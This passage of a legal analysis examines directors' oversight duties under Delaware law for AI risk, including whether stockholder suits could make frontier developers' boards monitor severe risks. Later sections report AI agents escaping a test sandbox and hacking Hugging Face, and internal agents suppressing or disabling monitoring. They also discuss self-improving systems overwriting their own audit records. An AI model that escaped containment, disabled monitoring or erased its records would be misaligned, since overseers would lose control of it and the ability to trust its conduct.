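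*Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026), by three lawyers at Akerman, gives the most exact instructions. AI washing means overstating what a company's AI can do. The paper recommends writing the responsible committee's assignment into its charter, so that the assignment survives a change of members. It also recommends a written rule for which audit findings go from the committee to the full board, with a lower threshold than for other operational risks, and having someone compare every public claim about the company's AI with the latest internal assessment.

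### Which advice the law requires

Law firms' lists of what boards should monitor overlap heavily and have changed less than the technology. In 2023, Holly Gregory of Sidley Austin told boards to ask about third-party products, reporting lines and legal compliance. *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026), written by Alston & Bird lawyers and published in Law360, adds that companies should check whether their contracts let vendors train AI on company data. The firms seldom distinguish what a Delaware court would demand from what a careful board would do anyway. The table below does, using the Caremark cases on ice cream, aircraft and hacking.

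| Advice | Some of those who give it | Position under Delaware case law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI uses | MoFo; Coleman and colleagues; Law360 | Prudence. No oversight ruling demands one, but a board without one may not know which uses are central. |
| Make a committee responsible | Coleman and colleagues; Akin Gump | Prudence as to form, since the full board can do the work. Having neither a committee nor regular discussion counted against the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing. |
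| Get regular reports | MoFo; Gregory | Required for a mission-critical compliance risk, in that directors must try in good faith to set up a way of hearing about it. They choose the timetable. |
| Escalate incidents | Giunta and Suvanto; Coleman and colleagues | A route to the board is part of the required system for a central compliance risk. A written threshold is prudence. Directors may not knowingly ignore a red flag that arrives. |
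| Oversee legal compliance | Lewis and Geltzer; Gregory | Required for central legal risks. Directors also may not knowingly let the company break any law. |
| Check vendors | Akin Gump; Law360 | Usually prudence. The answer could change if a vendor's system does central, regulated work, such as pricing insurance. |
| Keep detailed minutes | MoFo; Lipton | Prudence. The duty is to oversee, and minutes are evidence of it. |

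Even the required items apply only to some companies. The board of a retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions probably owes stockholders no duty to monitor these items, and a memo addressed to "every board" will overstate what such a company needs.

### Section 220 requests and board minutes

Stockholders usually learn what a board discussed by making a Section 220 request. The stockholder must have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and must offer a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

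In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of company records that stockholders can obtain. Until then, the court could order a company to hand over emails when its formal records were inadequate. The amended statute lists the records a stockholder can request, chiefly the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with actions they took, recent financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get records beyond the list, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are necessary and essential. But a company that has no minutes may have to produce a substitute for them, which could include emails.

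If an engineer emails a manager that a lending model is rejecting applicants unlawfully, a stockholder will now find it harder to get that email before suing. The minutes will show whether the warning, or anything like it, reached the directors. If the board heard a briefing but took no action, the slides might also fall outside the list of records stockholders can inspect, and the minutes could then be the only account of the meeting. Lipton counts missing records of active supervision among the main reasons some oversight claims have survived.

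The records can also help the defence. Under the amended statute, a company may hand them over on condition that any later complaint incorporates them by reference, as Coleman and colleagues explain. The judge can then read all of them, not just the passages the stockholder quoted. Board records of this kind did much to defeat the second Boeing suit.

Coleman and colleagues contrast weak and strong minutes for the same sort of meeting. The weak minutes record that the chief technology officer gave an update on AI and that the board took no action. The strong minutes record that the technology committee received a quarterly risk assessment, asked about a backlog in checking the models used for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), requested written answers within 30 days, and scheduled a follow-up for November.

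The strong minute is clearly better than the weak one, but by slightly less than the Akerman lawyers suggest. They write that the weak minute gives no protection under Caremark, but SolarWinds' directors won with a thin record, so even a weak minute can help. They also write that the strong minute satisfies both parts of the oversight standard, but it does so only if somebody returns to the subject in November. If nobody does, the company has a dated document showing that directors knew about the backlog and did not follow up.

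Skadden warned in its June 2026 newsletter that AI-produced content can become discoverable, which means the other side in a lawsuit could obtain it and use it against the company. If a company uses software to write its board minutes, an automatic transcript may preserve remarks, such as a joke about a regulator, that a person drafting the minutes could leave out.

### Whether boards need an AI expert

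Delaware does not require directors to understand AI. Legislators can demand expertise on a board, but they have not done so for AI. By contrast, Lipton notes that the Dodd-Frank Act makes large bank holding companies put at least one risk-management expert on a risk committee.

Several commentators nevertheless want AI expertise on the board itself. Akin Gump suggests making AI experience a criterion for at least one member of the audit, risk or governance committee. The Alston & Bird lawyers urge companies to add technically fluent directors, because briefings and training work best alongside people who already know the subject. They note that many AI systems are hard to inspect and that vendors can sometimes change them without the company's approval. Hawkins (2026) argues on commercial grounds, in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, that many boards lack the knowledge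 to guide strategy or explain their decisions credibly.

In *Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026), Debevoise partners Gesser, Juergens and Regner argue against appointing AI experts to boards. They say that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a public company needs in a director, and that very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a person. Appointing one also raises the question of why the board has no expert on cybersecurity or political risk. They also warn that other directors may defer to the expert, stop challenging managers and lose the incentive to learn, and that candidates often come from the technology industry and have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to vendors.

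The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, adds that boards have few seats. Over the years, commentators have called for directors with expertise in cybersecurity, human capital, supply chains and many other subjects. A board that appointed a specialist in each would have little room for people who know how to run the business.

A board without an AI expert also has to defer to someone, usually the managers it is supposed to check, so the objection about deference is weaker than it looks. Coleman and colleagues want directors to notice when a chief technology officer's assessment is more cautious than the company's press release, and a director who knows the field is more likely to do so. The shortage of candidates and the conflicts of interest are better reasons to hesitate over appointing an expert. The expert might also hesitate to join, because courts assess each director separately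 and someone appointed for understanding AI would struggle to argue that a warning about it was too technical.

Gesser and colleagues would welcome an AI expert on a board if that person is a good director in other respects, and they want every director to have basic AI literacy. Their reasoning favours an expert at the few companies for which AI is fundamental. Similarly, Boeing's settlement after the 737 MAX crashes called for directors with relevant expertise.

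For other companies, Debevoise relies on Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, under which a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on information from officers, employees or outside experts. The company must have chosen the experts with reasonable care, and the director must reasonably believe the subject is within their competence. A board can therefore act on a report from a specialist it hired to test a model. Debevoise describes the section as a defence in duty-of-care cases. In an oversight case, honest reliance on a competent adviser is strong evidence of good faith. Reliance does not help a director who knew the adviser was wrong, or who received the adviser's warning and did nothing.

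AI is also starting to complicate this right. In October 2026, Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen discussed whether boards can rely on reports that managers prepared with AI, in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The statute protects reliance on people, so a director would do best to rely on the officer who presents the report and ask how that officer checked it. Vieira says directors have already begun to ask managers how accurate such material is.

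In March 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that public companies disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity. The proposal would not have required companies to appoint such a director, but those without one might have felt some pressure to. The SEC dropped this disclosure requirement from the final rules in July 2023. It accepted that managers do most cybersecurity work and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without technical knowledge. Companies must instead describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have. The SEC's reasoning applies fairly well to AI at companies that buy it from others.

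### How many boards have AI oversight or AI skills

Estimates of AI expertise on boards vary widely. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) draws on data compiled in June 2026 by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote. ISS found that 68% of S&P 500 companies had at least one non-executive director with AI skills and 24% had three or more, while 96% had three or more with general technology skills. But a report that Hawkins cited in April put the share of S&P 500 companies with at least one director with AI expertise at 13%.

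Two months of recruiting cannot explain the gap, so the two counts must define expertise differently. The ISS definition looks generous. Of the directors ISS counts as having AI skills, 62% had joined their boards by the end of 2022, so companies did not recruit most of them in response to the boom that followed ChatGPT. These directors may have learned about AI since, or have long worked with older kinds of it, but the 68% figure does not mean that two-thirds of large companies have a specialist who could question an engineer about a model.

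Formal oversight is less common than AI skills. In an ISS study of 3,048 American companies, published in March 2026, only 245 (about 8%) disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, according to the Alston & Bird lawyers. Some of the others may oversee AI without disclosing it, and the sample includes many companies much smaller than those in the S&P 500. The same lawyers cite a Society for Corporate Governance survey of governance professionals at public companies. Most said their boards had discussed AI, but only a quarter of boards had formal oversight with defined responsibilities and reporting lines. About half had held or been offered AI training for directors, and 10% were recruiting directors with AI or technology expertise.

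Many companies also lack a complete inventory of their AI models, which is usually the first item on the law firms' lists. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies around the world, and 41% said their company had a complete formal inventory with an owner for each model. The same share said their company had testing procedures fully in place.

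## Whether the threat of lawsuits could make boards oversee frontier AI

Stockholders can already enforce the duty of oversight by suing, so using it to make the boards of frontier AI developers watch for severe risks would take no new statute or regulator. The threat of lawsuits would have this effect only if five things were true.

1. The directors of the leading developers owe the duty.
2. The duty covers severe AI risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control.
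3. A suit over such a risk could survive a motion to dismiss.
4. The prospect of a suit would change what directors do.
5. The change would make the public safer and would not just add paperwork.

### Where the developers are incorporated

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies. Their directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects, but they still owe the ordinary duty of oversight. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a Delaware corporation. Meta apparently still is too, since the CLS Blue Sky Blog's news list includes a Delaware fiduciary challenge to Meta's AI fundraising in November 2026.

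SpaceX is the main American frontier AI developer not covered by Delaware's oversight duty. It has been a Texas corporation since 2024 and took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. The duty also does not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

### Whether the duty covers severe AI risks

In Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (March 2026), Eran Kahana argues that boards already risk liability over recursive self-improvement. This is when an AI system changes the code or training procedures by which it improves, so that each version is better at making the next. The argument covers only systems whose changes last and compound, with little human review. Such a system can overwrite the records that explain its behaviour, leaving managers with nothing to audit or report to the board.

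Companies switch off permanent logs, or let a model deploy its own code changes without anyone's approval, partly because monitoring is expensive. Kahana infers that the resulting ignorance is deliberate, which would make it look more like bad faith than carelessness. But engineers and managers usually make these choices, and a court will ask what the directors knew. Saving money on monitoring also looks much like the business judgments that Delaware courts protect.

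Kahana concedes that no court has held that the safety of self-improving AI is mission-critical, and that a missing control does not by itself prove a systematic failure of oversight. The strongest case would be against directors who were told that particular design decisions would make the system impossible to monitor and who went ahead without adequate controls. Kahana would also hold the technology chief who designed the system responsible. An officer is more likely than a director to know that a design would prevent monitoring, but a stockholder can seldom pursue a claim against an officer if the board can judge the claim impartially.

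Kahana advises company lawyers to present AI risk to the board as a matter of legal compliance rather than business risk. Three state laws make that description partly accurate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

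New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

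Without such laws, directors who ignored the danger of a runaway model could argue, as SolarWinds' directors did, that no law required the company to control it. Now a developer that fails to publish its framework or report an incident breaks the law, and its board needs a way to learn of such violations. The Illinois audits may matter more in court than the fines, because an auditor's finding that the company broke the law is a clear red flag if it reaches the directors.

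These laws mostly require developers to document, disclose and submit to checks, so a company can comply and still release a dangerous model. Companies may also dispute whether they broke the law, as OpenAI has done (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). As Kahana acknowledges, failing to report to the state does not automatically amount to bad faith. Severe AI risk therefore falls only partly within the duty, chiefly where a statute requires the company to act on it.

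### Who could sue, and for whose loss

A stockholder's suit over AI safety would be about money the company lost. A hospital that a model attacked could sue the developer for its own losses, but it could not bring an oversight claim against the directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the public benefit statute does not change this, because it provides that directors owe no duty to outsiders based on the outsiders' interest in the stated public benefit. Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI abandoned its mission, according to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), but the state would decide whether to do so.

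Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement if they own enough stock. At an unlisted company such as OpenAI, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and at its offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

An ordinary oversight claim has no such minimum, but the plaintiff must generally have owned stock when the wrong occurred. People who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering can therefore sue over what its directors have done since, but not over earlier decisions.

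Claims that directors failed the balancing requirement are weak. Directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, failing that test does not count as bad faith under an exculpation clause, so they would not owe damages. Directors accused of neglecting safety would say they had made a balancing decision. A stockholder could reply that directors who made no effort to learn about a danger did not balance anything.

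Fried and Reiter mainly worry that directors with a public mission will harm investors, but their analysis also matters for oversight claims. OpenAI's charter provides that on safety and security its directors "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so they may not weigh stockholders' profits at all on these issues. Anthropic's directors may put safety ahead of profit but are never required to. A stockholder would struggle to sue either board for being too careful.

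OpenAI's directors could hardly argue that safety is peripheral to the business, because the company's charter puts it first. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California required OpenAI's parent foundation to keep a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A stockholder would therefore find it hard to show that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, and would probably have to prove that they ignored warnings.

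OpenAI also has fewer potential plaintiffs. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that fiduciary suits at venture-backed companies are rare because people in Silicon Valley worry that suing would hurt their reputations. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and the foundation 26%, and neither seems likely to sue. Current and former employees hold part of the rest, and one of them might sue. At Anthropic, a law firm that wants to bring a case can now look for a client among the public stockholders.

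### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's operating company and its parent foundation for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The suit names no directors as defendants.

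Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

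A stockholder suing OpenAI's directors over the break-in would first have to show what they knew beforehand. Bonta's allegations are about the company, and its directors may not have known everything it knew. The 80 incidents would help the stockholder only if reports of similar ones had reached the board before the break-in. The board might have heard about a separate escape, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that escape a day before its role in the Hugging Face attack. If the directors knew about it before the break-in and knowingly let unsafe testing continue, the stockholder would have the beginnings of a claim.

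It is harder to identify a law that OpenAI knowingly broke. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running. An expert told KQED that a foreign government that did the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The stockholder could cite the unfair-practices and nuisance claims, which the state has yet to prove.

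Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Failing to foresee something is usually carelessness, which is not enough for an oversight claim. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the attack surprised company officials and that OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained it. This helps OpenAI's directors, because they cannot have knowingly ignored a danger they had not heard about.

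OpenAI's directors have had many warnings since July. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" when it announced a subpoena in August, and California served its own subpoena on 30 September. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents escape again in a similar way, the directors will find it hard to claim they did not know about the danger.

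A stockholder would still have to show that the directors knowingly did nothing about the risk. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its models and overhaul its research systems, and it has described more isolated test environments and additional monitoring. A suit would be more likely to succeed if board minutes showed that the directors approved such measures and later let managers drop them to meet a launch date.

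For a stockholder's suit to succeed, OpenAI must also have suffered a loss. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged practices, so a stockholder might do best to wait until the state has won or settled. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* reports that the federal regulator's fine may have been crucial to the survival of the claims in the Meta privacy case. Suits of this kind tend to follow public enforcement, so they are a poor substitute for it.

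### What directors stand to lose

The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million in 2020, and insurers paid the settlement of the first Boeing case. The Meta settlement brought the company $190 million in cash and changes to its whistleblower programme, standards for independent directors and insider trading policies, according to Scott-Scott's *Case Study*. Stockholders had sought $8 billion for the company from Mark Zuckerberg and the other defendants personally (DLA Piper, 2025), so it recovered less than 3% of the claim. The totals for Blue Bell and Meta do not show what, if anything, individual directors paid.

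Delaware does not let a company indemnify directors for a settlement or judgment in a derivative suit, because the company would be paying itself. The company can cover their legal costs if they acted in good faith, and it can buy insurance for the rest. These policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a court has made a final finding of it. Directors who settle therefore usually keep their coverage, while those who lose at trial may not. Plaintiffs' lawyers also like settlements, because collecting from insurers is easier than collecting from individuals.

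The Meta defendants settled on the second day of trial, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The prospect of testifying may deter a billionaire more than the money at stake. But the stockholders also had reasons to settle. According to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*, their privacy expert, Neil Richards, admitted under cross-examination that he could not say whether the company had violated its agreement with the regulator.

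*How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, Yehonatan Shiman's September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, opens with the Meta trial. The title's criticism seems fair if one compares the attention the doctrine receives with its results. Even the Meta case, which reached trial, ended without a ruling. But directors respond to the risk they think they face. Client memos may lead some of them to overestimate that risk, which could still make a board ask for better reports.

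Directors of AI companies also face pressure not to intervene. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reversed itself within days, and most of its members had to step down, as Fried and Reiter recount. A director would have good reason to fear a revolt like that more than a lawsuit that might come years later and that insurance would probably cover.

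If lawsuits began to frighten directors, their companies could move to another state. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require plaintiffs in derivative suits to hold up to 3% of the stock, a stake worth billions of dollars at the largest developers. To keep companies from leaving, Delaware passed a bill in 2025 that made deals with controlling stockholders harder to challenge. The bill was drafted after the governor met Meta's representatives, but it did not address Caremark claims, according to Global Current News. OpenAI would probably find it harder to move, because Delaware's attorney general supervises its parent foundation.

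### Whether the public would be safer

Most of the damage from a severe AI failure would fall on people outside the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, call AI safety "one giant negative externality", meaning that a developer can impose costs on others that it does not bear. Suppose a model did a trillion dollars of damage and its developer could pay only $100 billion. An oversight suit would seek to recover the company's loss, which would not include the $900 billion left unpaid.

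Stockholders have tried to make directors consider losses outside the company. A 2022 suit accused Meta's directors of harming investors with diversified portfolios by considering only Meta's value. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed it in 2024, according to *Delaware Win for Meta Platforms Inc. Preserving Corporate Law Protections* (2024) by Orrick, the firm that defended Meta. A pension fund that owns shares in an AI developer may also own shares in banks and hospitals that the developer's models could damage. After Laster's ruling, the fund would struggle to argue that the developer's directors owed it a duty to protect those other investments.

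Better reporting to the board could still prevent some harm. Weiss distinguishes companies that neglect safety for profit from those that fail to recognise a danger. Reporting helps more in the second case, since directors who hear that agents have escaped one test can ask what will stop them in the next. It helps less when directors understand the risk and want to proceed. Directors of ordinary corporations can already put safety first if they can plausibly say that it serves stockholders in the long run, as Weiss notes, but the law seldom requires them to.

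Boeing's experience suggests that the benefit could be limited. The board's new safety committee did not prevent the door-plug accident, but its records helped the directors defeat the second suit. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but a court that asks whether directors tried to monitor safety will credit the board for having the committee whether or not the planes become safer. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, a power that the duty of oversight does not require.

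Competition reduces the benefit further. If fear of a lawsuit led one developer's directors to hold back a dangerous model, a rival could release something similar. McDonnell and Rozenshtein make this point about developers with unusual governance, and it applies equally to a Delaware company competing with SpaceX or DeepSeek.
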